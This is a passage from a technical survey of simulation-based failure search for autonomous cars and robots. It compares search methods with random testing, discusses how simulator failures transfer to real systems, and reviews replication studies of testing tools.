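People choose the axes of the grid, and their choice affects what the search finds. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of axes for the walking robot. Novelty search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was less sensitive to the choice of axes and found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with every pair.

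*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) deliberately uses this effect. One of its axes is the highest probability that a robot assigns to a goal the person does not want. The search must therefore fill both cells where the robot inferred the wrong goal and cells where it inferred the right one but still failed, for example because its path ran towards its joint limits.

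A useful axis may become obvious only after a failure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had an axis for the distance between the bottles but none for whether the bottles stood in line. They suggest that researchers start with some axes, study the failures, and add axes based on what they learn.

Using all the settings as axes would avoid the choice, but the number of cells grows too fast. A cell has eight neighbours in a grid with two axes, 242 with five and over 14 million with 15. Distances also become less informative. If scenarios have two settings, each between 0 and 1, the distance between two random scenarios averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With the 300 settings of the step-by-step pedestrian model, it averages 7.07, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Nearly all pairs are then about equally far apart, and a setting that determines whether the car crashes contributes no more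 to the distance than one that has no effect. Most of these searches therefore use two or three behaviours chosen by hand.

### Has the search found every important failure mode?

Ecologists face a similar question when they ask how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, including an estimate that Alan Turing devised during wartime work on the Enigma codes. Suppose the tester has n failures and f₁ failure modes that appear exactly once. The chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is then approximately

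f₁/n.

To see why, we can remove one failure from the list at random. The probability that it was the only example of its mode is f₁/n. In that case, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the list. If 200 failures fall into 12 modes and three of them appear once, the estimate is 1.5%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes formulas that also estimate how many new kinds a longer test would find.

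For random runs from the natural distribution, the estimate converts directly into a risk per run. If 10 million runs produce 100 failures and four failure modes appear exactly once each, the unseen modes together have a probability of about four in 10 million per run, or 4% of the failure rate. This figure applies only to the simulated system and does not measure how severe the unseen failures are.

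The estimate assumes that failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A search violates this assumption, and the more often it repeats a failure, the fewer modes appear exactly once and the more complete the list misleadingly looks. For the 36.8 failures of the genetic search in the DonkeyCar study, with their 33 copies, the estimated chance of a new mode would probably have been close to zero. Ranking new roads with the same predictor found several more modes. If the tester instead draws from a fixed proposal distribution, they can correct for it by summing the importance weights of the modes seen once and dividing by the number of runs. This still fails if the proposal almost never draws from one of the failure regions.

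The estimate also depends on how the tester groups the failures. If each of the 200 unique highway collisions counted as its own mode, f₁/n would be 100%, and the tester would expect every further collision to be new. If the tester grouped the same collisions into 12 patterns, the estimate could be near zero.

Comparing two different searches is another way to check whether the list of failure modes is complete. If one search finds ten modes, the other finds eight, and six are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8/6, or about 13, one more than the 12 on the combined list. This estimate assumes that the searches miss modes independently. Two searches that use the same score tend to miss the same modes, such as the low sun that leaves the gap unchanged until the camera fails, and their agreement then makes the list look more complete than it is.

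A claim that a list contains every important failure mode therefore needs a definition of "important" and fresh random runs. Suppose the tester finalizes the list and the grouping, then makes N runs from the natural distribution. If every failure in those runs belongs to a known mode, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the missing modes have a combined probability of at most 3/N. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million runs, or about $47,000 at the cost of the truck planner's simulations. More runs cannot reveal a failure that the simulator cannot produce, and Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and lost data packets as examples.

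## Whether simulated failures carry over to the real system

Every failure found in simulation is a prediction about the real system, called the target, for which the simulator is a proxy. A simulator-only failure occurs in the proxy but not in the target, and engineers waste time on it. For example, a simulated car may hit a pedestrian because the simulator gives its tyres too little grip. A simulator-hidden failure occurs in the target but not in the proxy, so it is still present when the car goes into service. For example, glare may blind the real camera, but the simulator does not render glare.

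### Why search favours the simulator's own faults

As a controller improves, simulator errors cause a larger share of the collisions found in random testing. Suppose a simulator produces a false collision in one of every 100,000 runs. If the controller's real failure rate is one in 1,000, about 99% of the collisions are genuine. If training cuts that rate to one in a million, only about 9% are.

Search further raises the share of failures caused by simulator faults, because it follows a score that the simulator computes. If a fault in the physics lets the pedestrian pass through a parked van and appear in front of the car, the adversary can easily earn its reward this way and keeps repeating the scenario. A penalty on unlikely scenarios doesn't prevent this, because it measures how probable the pedestrian's movements are, and the simulator can handle even ordinary movements badly.

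If the simulator fails to reproduce a real failure, the simulated run looks safe, with a wide safety margin. The search therefore moves away from that failure, and running more simulations only makes the search more thorough elsewhere.

### Runs that end differently on repetition

A failure that doesn't recur on the real system may not recur in the simulator either. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated one scenario 20 times with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In four runs the car turned left from the wrong lane and hit another vehicle; in the other 16 it avoided the collision. The probability of failure is therefore about 20%, although with only 20 runs it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. At 20%, a tester would need 14 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the collision again. One safe run on a test track would be very weak evidence that the simulated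 failure wasn't genuine.

Of 6,158 scenarios generated by eight testing tools, 187 gave different collision outcomes when repeated. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but messages from the other components reach it at slightly different moments in each run. Huai and colleagues recorded those messages and replayed them to the planner alone. The replays reproduced the faulty plans behind 658 collisions every time, and took 44% to 78% less time than repeating whole simulations until the failure recurred.

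The share of unstable scenarios can be much higher. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a neural network driver through a standard set of 220 short routes in CARLA, a detailed simulator built on a game engine. The verdict changed between repetitions in 43.6% of the scenarios, and the rule against hitting other vehicles was among those most affected. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, the verdict changed in 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The learned drivers also differed, so the choice of simulator may not explain the whole gap. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) had already shown, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, that rerunning tests can change both the scores that guide a randomised search and the number of failures it finds.

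Sometimes the randomness comes from the controller. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested several systems, including GR00T N1.7, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions and generates each action from random noise. They shortened failing tests by cutting out a part, running the rest several times, and keeping the cut if the same kind of failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the run had fewer chances to drift before the critical moment. Shorter, more reliable tests should also be better candidates for trials on the real system, where every extra minute costs money.

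### From one simulator to another

Rerunning a failure in a second simulator is an inexpensive check before any real test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three neural networks failed to keep a car in its lane. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three of their simulators. When they searched in one simulator, 47% of the failures were valid. The share rose to 65% when they searched in two simulators separately and reran each one's failures in the other. It rose to 70% when they ran every scenario in both simulators during the search and favoured scenarios on which the two agreed.

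The best pair of simulators depended on the controller, so a tester would not know in advance which pair to use. With one pair, 99% of the failures found for a convolutional network and 98% of those for a transformer were valid, but only 25% were valid for a third network, which also received a planned path. For the convolutional network, a single-simulator search found about as many valid failures as the best pair but more invalid ones, so rerunning its failures afterwards to remove the invalid ones would have given a similar list.

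Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence if they share a simplification. If none of them models glare, none will show a failure caused by glare from a low sun. Discarding failures that the simulators disagree on can also remove a genuine failure that only one simulator is detailed enough to show.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) examined differences in simulator detail by running 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two driving programs, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the exact position of every obstacle, whereas in the detailed one the software had to detect obstacles with simulated lidar. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but almost all of these were safe runs. The detailed simulators reproduced only 6.5% of the failures seen in the simple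 ones for Autoware Mini and 9.3% for FrenetiX. The simple simulators reproduced only 11.3% and 25.4%, respectively, of the failures seen in the detailed ones.

These published figures are not quite consistent. The failure figures for Autoware Mini imply the agreement rate given for FrenetiX, and vice versa. The figures also imply that failures occurring only in the simpler simulator were more common than missed failures, while the paper's text says the opposite. On either reading, a simulator that passed every scenario would have agreed with the detailed one more often than the simpler simulator did, and for one of the two programs, scenarios that failed in the simpler simulator were less likely than average to fail in the detailed one.

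Searches that used only the less detailed simulator found correspondingly few failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. In a task where another car cuts in, an average of 613 tests produced none. In an emergency-braking task, 663 tests produced 17, compared with 76 from 360 tests in the detailed simulator.

SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and uses the faster, less detailed one only when the predicted probability of agreement exceeds 0.8. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as detailed simulation alone. Only part of that gain came from the classifier, since SimFusion found just 17% to 22% more than choosing the simulator at random. It also missed some failures. When a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator was rerun in the detailed one, 20% failed in the braking task and 16% in the FrenetiX task.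 Adaptive stress testing that starts in a faster simulator, described earlier, can also miss failures that appear only in the detailed one.

### Using the proxy to choose real tests

When a real test is expensive, a tester can use the proxy to decide which test to run next. Parashar and colleagues do this with the selection rule outlined earlier, as part of a cycle that repeats until the budget for target tests runs out:

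1. Fit a model to the target tests so far, beginning with a small random set. The model predicts how severely the target would fail in any scenario.
2. Rank all candidates by a coverage score and shortlist the top k.
3. Correct the predictions for the shortlist with proxy runs of similar scenarios.
4. Drop every candidate whose corrected prediction is below the failure threshold.
5. Group the rest into as many clusters as there are tests in the round, and test the candidate nearest the centre of each.

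The coverage score depends on clusters of scenarios already tested. If a candidate lies at a distance d_k from the centre of cluster k, whose typical spread is l_k, the probability that it belongs to none of the clusters is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_k² / 2l_k²)).

Let Z be the cluster to which the candidate belongs, with "none" as one of the options, and let R record whether testing it would open up new ground. The score is the mutual information between the two,

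I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Parashar and colleagues intend this to favour candidates that lie between clusters or far from all of them. Taken literally, the formula gives very distant candidates almost no score. At three spreads from a lone cluster, the probability of "none" is already 99%, so little uncertainty about Z remains for R to reduce. The search should therefore expand from known ground in moderate steps.

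#### The local correction

The correction in step 3 is a control variate, applied to the neighbourhood of one candidate instead of the whole scenario space. It uses n nearby scenarios that have both a model prediction and a proxy run, and k others that have only a proxy run. If the n proxy runs were milder than the other k and the proxy tends to rise and fall with the target, the correction raises the predicted severity. The variance of the prediction falls to

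1 − (k / (n + k)) ρ²

of its original size, where ρ is the local correlation between the proxy results and the model's predictions for the target. Even with unlimited proxy runs, a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 removes 2%.

The method pairs proxy runs with predictions because there are too few target tests to fill each neighbourhood. The correction makes those predictions steadier, but Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove bias in the model. If the model's training data include no target failures in low sun and the proxy doesn't simulate glare, the corrected prediction will still be "safe".

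#### Four tasks

| Task | Proxy | Target | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Playback of recorded driving | Simulation that responds to the planner | Time to collision below 0.3 seconds |
| SIMPLER | Robot arm in one simulator | The same task with different visuals | The arm does not lift a drinks can |
| Quadruped | Simulated four-legged robot | Real robot | Error in following a commanded speed above 0.7 |
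| KITTI | Synthetic copies of street images | Real street images | Poor detection of vehicles |

Only one of these targets is a real machine. On nuPlan, with 170 target tests, 32% of the scenarios the method tested failed, compared with 21% to 23% for random selection at the three severity thresholds examined. That is about 1.4 times as many failures, below the paper's headline figure of up to twice as many.

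SIMPLER scores a run only as a success or a failure, so the search has no near misses to guide it. Without the coverage step, the method did no better than random selection. The failures it found fell into two groups, one with the camera shifted left of its usual position and one with it shifted right, and visual clutter was the main cause of difficulty. In some of these failures, the proxy arm lifted the can but the target arm did not, so a search of the proxy alone would have missed them.

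The baseline for the real robot was BAMS, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian process to proxy and target results together. The table gives the share of tests that reached each severity.

| Failure threshold | Parashar and colleagues | BAMS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% ± 10% | 50% ± 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% ± 10% | 30% ± 20% |
| 1.0 | 20% ± 10% | 0% |

BAMS stayed close to the threshold and missed the severe failures. These figures come from two repetitions of 30 tests each, so only the difference at 1.0 is reasonably strong evidence. Besides the difference in physics, the simulated robot used a trained controller and the real one used its manufacturer's. Some of the real failures occurred when a fast-moving robot reached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. An engineer might attribute those failures to the size of the test area.

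#### What each step contributes

On the KITTI driving images, Parashar and colleagues also tested the coverage score alone and a version without proxy runs. Coverage here is the average distance between the failures found.

| Version | Share failing, severity 0.5 or more | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Coverage score alone | 11% | 0.91 |
| No clustering | 22% | 0.58 |
| No coverage shortlist | 30% | 0.60 |
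| No shortlist and no clustering | 32% | 0.48 |
| More model predictions in place of proxy runs | 14% | 0.79 |

The coverage score alone produced the most varied failures but fewer than half as many as the full method. Greedy selection, without clustering, found nearly as many failures as the full method, but they were less varied, as described earlier. At a severity of 0.7, every version found between 1% and 3%, which is too few to rank them.

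The proxy runs helped on KITTI, where their correlation with the target was about 0.5. They raised the share of failing cases from 14% to 24%, and the share of failures that the model identified from 18% to 49%. On nuPlan, the correlation in the failure regions was about 0.15. Leaving out the proxy there raised the share of failures slightly, from 32% to 35%, and lowered coverage from 0.98 to 0.95, a difference within the variation between repetitions. Testers would benefit from knowing the correlation before running the proxy, but the 20 random tests that started the nuPlan search are barely enough to distinguish 0.15 from 0.5.

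### Failure rates from many simulated runs and few real ones

A tester can also estimate the real failure rate more precisely by combining a limited number of real tests with correlated simulator results. *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* (Luo et al., 2025) and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) both present methods for doing this.

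In the simplest version, the tester corrects the simulated failure rate by the average difference in paired tests. Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. The tester repeats 100 of those scenarios on the real system, which fails in 7, while the simulated system failed in 5 of them. The simulator therefore understates the failure rate by about two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6%. This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, as long as the tester draws the paired scenarios at random.

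How much simulation can reduce the number of real tests depends on the correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which can be tiny for pass/fail results. The outcome shares published for SimFusion imply correlations of about 0.05 and −0.14 between the low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. Even unlimited low-fidelity runs would then reduce the number of high-fidelity runs needed by at most 2%. A simulator can agree with the target on four scenarios in five and still be almost useless for reducing the number of tests needed on the target.

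Like random testing, paired testing needs very large samples to show that failures are rare. If the simulator and the real system both pass the same 100 tests, the rate of failures that the simulator misses could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Showing that this rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 real tests with no such failure, and adding simulated runs would not reduce that number.

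### World models as test environments

Robot developers have begun to replace hand-built simulators with world models, neural networks that generate the next camera images from the robot's actions. A world model learns from recordings, so developers don't have to build the scene or tune its physics. In the study by Xu and colleagues described earlier, a world model only ranked the scenarios and a simulator then ran the selected ones, so a mistaken prediction wasted a simulator run. When the world model is itself the test environment, no simulator run follows to catch a mistaken prediction, and the error goes into the test result.

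In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 381 hours of recordings of a robot arm clearing a table. They ran seven versions of a learned controller from matching starting positions on the real robot and in generated video. Human judges, who did not know which videos were real, scored whether the arm followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. The correlation between real and generated success rates was 0.93.

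That figure pools three criteria of very different difficulty. The controllers followed instructions 80% of the time on average but placed objects correctly only 23% of the time. A predictor that used only these averages, with no information about individual controllers, would already reach a correlation of about 0.76.

SC3-Eval includes a check for failures that occur only in the simulator. The network that generates the images also infers which actions would have produced them, and the run stops if these differ too much from the actions the controller chose. Without this check, the correlation fell to 0.87. The check may still miss an image that matches the arm's movement but shows it holding a cup that would have slipped from its grip.

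Tseng and colleagues also sorted every run by the first criterion it failed. Their model reproduced the real outcome category more often than three other world models, both for successful runs and for each of the three kinds of failure. However, the model takes about 30 seconds to simulate a 20-second run on one high-end processor, so 300,000 random runs would take over 100 days.

#### Do they reproduce how a controller fails?

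Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*WorldFailBench*, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, running each of five learned controllers 50 times on each task. They labelled every failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage at which the task went wrong. To measure ordinary random variation, they ran the conventional simulator a second time.

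| Measure | Reference repeated | Seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across controllers | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 6 points | 16 to 34 points |
| Correlation of failure frequencies at each stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The model with the best correlation for success rate, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage of failure. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, a controller failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In one world model, these rates were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have worked on placement when the main problem was the grasp.

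Two of the world models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, appear in both studies. In SC3-Eval, their correlations with real success rates ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 when the controller responded to the generated images. In WorldFailBench, they were 0.17 and −0.08. The studies used different robots, tasks and training, and they also calculated the correlations differently. WorldFailBench compares controllers within each task, which excludes the easy part of the prediction, that some tasks or criteria are harder than others.

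Zhang and colleagues also looked for small scene changes that made a controller much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with new random seeds. The best world model for each type of change correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 69% of pairs for an object's position, 59% for its orientation and 76% for its size. Repeating the reference runs gave the correct direction in 95% to 100% of pairs.

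The predicted changes were also too small in 400 of 420 comparisons. When a bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees, one controller's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, four predicted an improvement and one predicted no change. Underestimating changes is a serious defect for failure search, which relies on scores that get worse as a scenario approaches failure. If a world model doesn't predict the drop, a real failure becomes simulator-hidden.

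#### Searching for inputs that break a world model

Testers can also apply the search methods to the world model itself. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary starting conditions and action sequences for which a world model's predictions are badly wrong. Their method, BasinLens, uses a Gaussian process to search the whole input space and makes small edits to the worst inputs found so far. Each edit replaces one setting with another permitted value, so the environment could still produce every input.

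In the main test, a simulated agent pushed a T-shaped block, and the search could try 64 of 12,016 starting conditions. It found an error above a fixed limit in 54.7% of its attempts, compared with 40.6% for a Gaussian process alone and 10.9% for random search. The lead over the Gaussian process could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Shi and colleagues report that standard search can do as well or better when the inputs have few dimensions or are all of one kind.

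After each search, the researchers retested selected inputs with new random seeds, and the errors remained high. They separately tested inputs that were one small edit away from the worst ones. The average error score for these neighbours was 1.25, compared with at most 0.61 around other inputs, so the faults covered whole regions of the input space.

A map of such regions would help a tester who searches a world model for controller failures. A failure found in one of these regions is suspect and needs confirmation outside the world model, and a safe run there is just as suspect. But finding the regions requires the true outcome of every input tried. Shi and colleagues got these outcomes from a conventional simulator, using eight runs per input. At that rate, a single search of 64 inputs on a real robot would take 512 physical runs.

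## How the search methods compare with random testing and with each other

Most papers that introduce a search method report that it beats random testing. The size of the gain depends on what the researchers count and how carefully they run the random baseline. When independent teams repeated two such comparisons, much of the advantage disappeared.

### Four measures

Researchers judge a search by one or more of these results:

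- the number of runs to the first failure, which averages 1/P for random testing at a failure rate of P;
- the number of failures found within a fixed budget;
- the number of distinct failures, counted by cell, cluster or cause;
- the error of the estimated failure rate, measured against a very large random test.

A search method can beat random testing on one measure but not on another. MAP-Elites, the grid-based search described earlier, found about three times as many failures as random testing in 5,000 runs of a lunar lander. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) reports that, on another lander controller, MAP-Elites took an average of 567 runs to find its first failure, compared with 533 for random testing. MAP-Elites finds many failures by making small changes to the first ones, so it has little advantage until it has found one.

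A search can also find failures quickly but misjudge how common they are. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between tools that try to make simulated systems break their requirements. One requirement was that an automatic gearbox stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The tool Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, after 67 runs on average, but its 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that violate the requirement ran from zero to zero. Random sampling needed 74 runs on average to find one, which implies a share of roughly 1.3%.

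### What makes a comparison fair

When a search method is compared with random testing or another method, its budget has to include every run used to prepare the search, such as the 500,000 runs that shaped the proposal distribution for highway driving. It also matters whether the budget is measured in runs or hours, because a method that spends a minute analysing each one-second run looks efficient if researchers count only runs.

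A fair comparison of search methods has to include unsuccessful trials, but the competition report averages the number of runs over successful trials only. In one task, five simulated cars had to keep a minimum distance from each other. The tool ForeSee found a violation in every trial, after 102 runs on average. Another tool, ATheNA, averaged 47 runs when it succeeded, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials, and the other seven each used the full limit of 1,500 runs. Counting all ten trials, ATheNA used about 3,500 runs per success.

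The number of runs to the first failure varies widely by chance. For random testing, its standard deviation is about equal to its average, so the average has a standard error of 22% over 20 trials and 45% over five. If a new method has the same kind of scatter and is truly twice as fast, 20 trials of each will separate the two by only about 2.2 standard errors.

Search can save many runs over random testing only if the controller rarely fails. If it fails once in 20 runs, random testing finds a failure after 20 runs on average, so even a perfect search can save only 19 on average.

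### MDPFuzz and its simpler version

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, starts with a pool of random scenarios. It measures how much the controller's total reward changes when it alters each scenario slightly, and picks the most sensitive scenarios most often. It then changes the chosen scenario and runs the result. If the controller passes, the new scenario joins the pool if its reward was lower than its parent's or if its sequence of states s₀, s₁, … was unfamiliar. MDPFuzz calculates familiarity as

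p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × … ,

where two mixtures of Gaussians, fitted to earlier runs, supply the probability densities. The original study found that this familiarity test, which its authors called coverage guidance, led to more failures than the same search without it.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) first reran the original code and found serious bugs. In CoopNavi, the landmark task described earlier, the program overwrote the starting positions in its pool with the positions at the end of each run. New tests therefore began where old ones had finished, and many were probably very short. The code for the simpler version was missing from three of the four tasks. In the fourth, that code still calculated familiarity without using the result, which wasted part of its time budget.

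With the bugs fixed and equal time for both versions, the simpler one found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except driving in the CARLA simulator. In those three tasks, it needed less than half the time to complete as many tests.

Mazouni and Gotlieb then wrote both versions from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks. Each method had 5,000 runs per trial, including 1,000 to fill the pool, and five trials per task, or three in CARLA. The simpler version found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz in aircraft collision avoidance, 33% more in CARLA, and about as many in the other tasks. None of the twenty combinations of settings tried for the Gaussian mixtures was clearly best. The familiarity threshold hardly mattered, because nearly all the familiarity values were close to zero or enormous, as one would expect from a product of so many densities.

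Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. They tied with it in the lunar lander, where the controller failed in only about 0.5% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the seven. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran 4 million evenly spaced lunar lander scenarios because they suspected that the failures were spread too evenly for a search to exploit. They found dense clusters of failures that the searches should have been able to use. In CARLA and the landmark task, random testing seemed to find a wider range of failures, while the searches concentrated on a few clusters.

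### A reinforcement-learning tester on three routes

Haq and colleagues reported in 2023 that MORLOT, a tester based on reinforcement learning, beat random testing of TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. MORLOT controls a vehicle ahead of the car, a pedestrian and the weather. It searches for ways to make the car break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and avoiding collisions.

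Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with 20 four-hour trials per method on each of three routes. They noticed that an option in the published code changed how the program detected collisions. By default, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. In many collisions, the simulator's sensors registered an impact while that distance was still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor fired, so these collisions were counted for MORLOT but not for random testing.

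The table gives the average number of violations per trial.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distance only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Left turn | 16.4 | 5.5 | 15.4 |
| Right turn | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

With the same collision detection, MORLOT had no measurable advantage. Giamattei and colleagues found that it was hardly learning. MORLOT stores the value of each action in a table with one row per state, and a state consists of 19 continuous numbers. The same 19 numbers almost never recur, so MORLOT kept adding new rows and rarely used an old one. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. The car never hit one in these trials, but MORLOT earned high rewards for getting it close.

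The team then replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned to similar states, and trained it only to cause a collision with the vehicle ahead. The training time counted towards the four hours. The network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn.

The tester did poorly on the left turn because of its reward. It received 1/distance at every step and a million points for a collision, so it learned to steer the vehicle in front back towards the car. This brought a steady reward but seldom caused a crash on that route. Random testing did well there almost by accident. Only 4 of its 17 possible actions affected that vehicle's steering or throttle, and these tended to cancel each other out, so the vehicle went straight on at the bend, hit an obstacle and stopped with its rear in the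 car's lane.

On all three routes, TransFuser crashed because it failed to avoid a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The neural network tester's extra collisions therefore may not have revealed any new fault.

### Prior random testing

The reward gives a search little guidance when the controller is nearly perfect. In Cart Pole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so a search can't use the reward to tell which runs nearly failed. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore the reward. Their method, prior random testing, spreads the scenarios evenly but starts with those that should be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting quickly.

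It builds each new scenario one setting at a time:

1. For every setting, sort the values used so far and find the widest gap. A gap between two values counts for half its width, and a gap at the edge of the range counts in full.
2. Take the setting with the largest gap relative to its range. Choose a value near the middle of that gap, or near the edge of the range if the gap is there.
3. Keep only the earlier scenarios closest to that value. With N scenarios and M settings, the share kept is N^(−1/M).
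4. Repeat with the remaining settings, using only the scenarios kept.

Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the earlier values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A new value between 0.3 and 0.7 can be at most 0.2 from the nearest earlier value, while one above 0.7 can be up to 0.3 away, so the method picks a value near 1 next and then one near 0.5. With three settings and 1,000 earlier scenarios, the method keeps about 100 of those scenarios after choosing a value for the first setting and about 10 after the second.

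Because gaps at the edge count in full, the method tests extreme values first, which suits tasks where extreme starting conditions are hardest. But in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the hardest start should be at rest near the bottom of the valley, in the middle of the range. Lin and colleagues therefore rearrange each range so that its edges move to the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value t becomes 0.5 − t in the lower half and 1.5 − t in the upper half.

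#### Results

The comparison used four controllers that failed in 0.056% to 0.226% of random scenarios. CureFuzz resembles MDPFuzz but uses a curiosity score instead of a familiarity score, and G-Model trains a generative model to produce scenarios. The table shows the average number of runs to the first failure over 20 trials. The last row is 1/P, calculated from 100,000 random runs of each controller.

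| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random testing, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Random testing, calculated | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

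Lin and colleagues report that their method reduces the testing needed by more than half in every task, compared with random testing. Measured against the calculated averages for random testing, the reductions are 86%, 88%, 75% and 41%. The random trials for the humanoid were probably unlucky, which made the reduction there look larger. The method's advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites on that task could also be due to chance.

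MDPFuzz was fastest in Mountain Car, but it first had to collect 2,000 random scenarios that the controller passed, and the 96 runs apparently exclude them. A tester would have about a 67% chance of finding a failure while collecting those scenarios. In the humanoid task, the familiarity calculation took about 553 seconds per run, so the preparation alone would take more than 12 days. Lin and colleagues switched off the calculation for that task, so they tested a version close to the simpler one that Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend.

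The rewards in each task explain much of how the guided methods performed. In Cart Pole, the rewards are flat, and all four guided methods did worse than random testing. In the lander task, some safe runs in the middle of the range earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures near the edge. This may also explain the tie in Mazouni and Gotlieb's study, although they tested a different controller. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures and lead the search towards them.

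#### How much comes from knowing where to look

Spacing the runs evenly cannot by itself produce savings as large as those in the first three tasks. Suppose the tester doesn't know where the failures are, so every planned run has the same chance P of finding one. After n runs, the chance of having found a failure is at most nP. The average number of runs to the first failure therefore cannot be much below 1/(2P), which is half the average for random testing. The rest of the saving in those tasks must come from testing the hard scenarios first.

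That advantage depends on the tester's guess and on the range of each setting. Lin and colleagues changed the usual ranges in three tasks, and the performance of a method that tests the edges first depends on where those edges are. But they confirmed that other controllers could handle the hardest starting conditions, so the failures were avoidable. A slightly wrong guess can still help. The Mountain Car failures were to the right of the predicted spot, but the method needed only a quarter of the runs.

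Because the method does not use the natural distribution p(x), it cannot estimate a failure rate, and the first failures it finds may come from combinations of extreme values that almost never occur in use.

#### Blocks and scattered points

Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of nine controllers, three for each of the simpler tasks, using up to 100,000 runs per controller. Most failures formed solid blocks where the task was hardest, even when the controllers were trained with different algorithms. Others were isolated points elsewhere in the range.

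The shape of the failure region determines which methods can help. If failures form a block, a small change to a failing scenario usually gives another failure, so evolutionary searches and failure predictors work well. Spacing tests evenly also helps, because scenarios close to one that passes are less likely to fail. If a failure is an isolated point, results from neighbouring scenarios don't help locate it, so all of these methods do about as well as random testing, or worse if they concentrate their runs elsewhere.

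Nobody could draw such a map for the humanoid, whose starting pose has 47 settings.

### Where random testing keeps up

Guo and colleagues, who trained the adversary with adjustable hostility, say that random testing is unstructured and often produces trivial disturbances. The competition results are more mixed. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find a violation over ten trials, each limited to 1,500 runs, or 100 for the reinforcement learner. The averages exclude trials that found no violation.

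| Requirement | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Optimiser (ForeSee) | Language model | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | none found | 31 | 473 (8 of 10) | 1 | 1,132 (5 of 10) |
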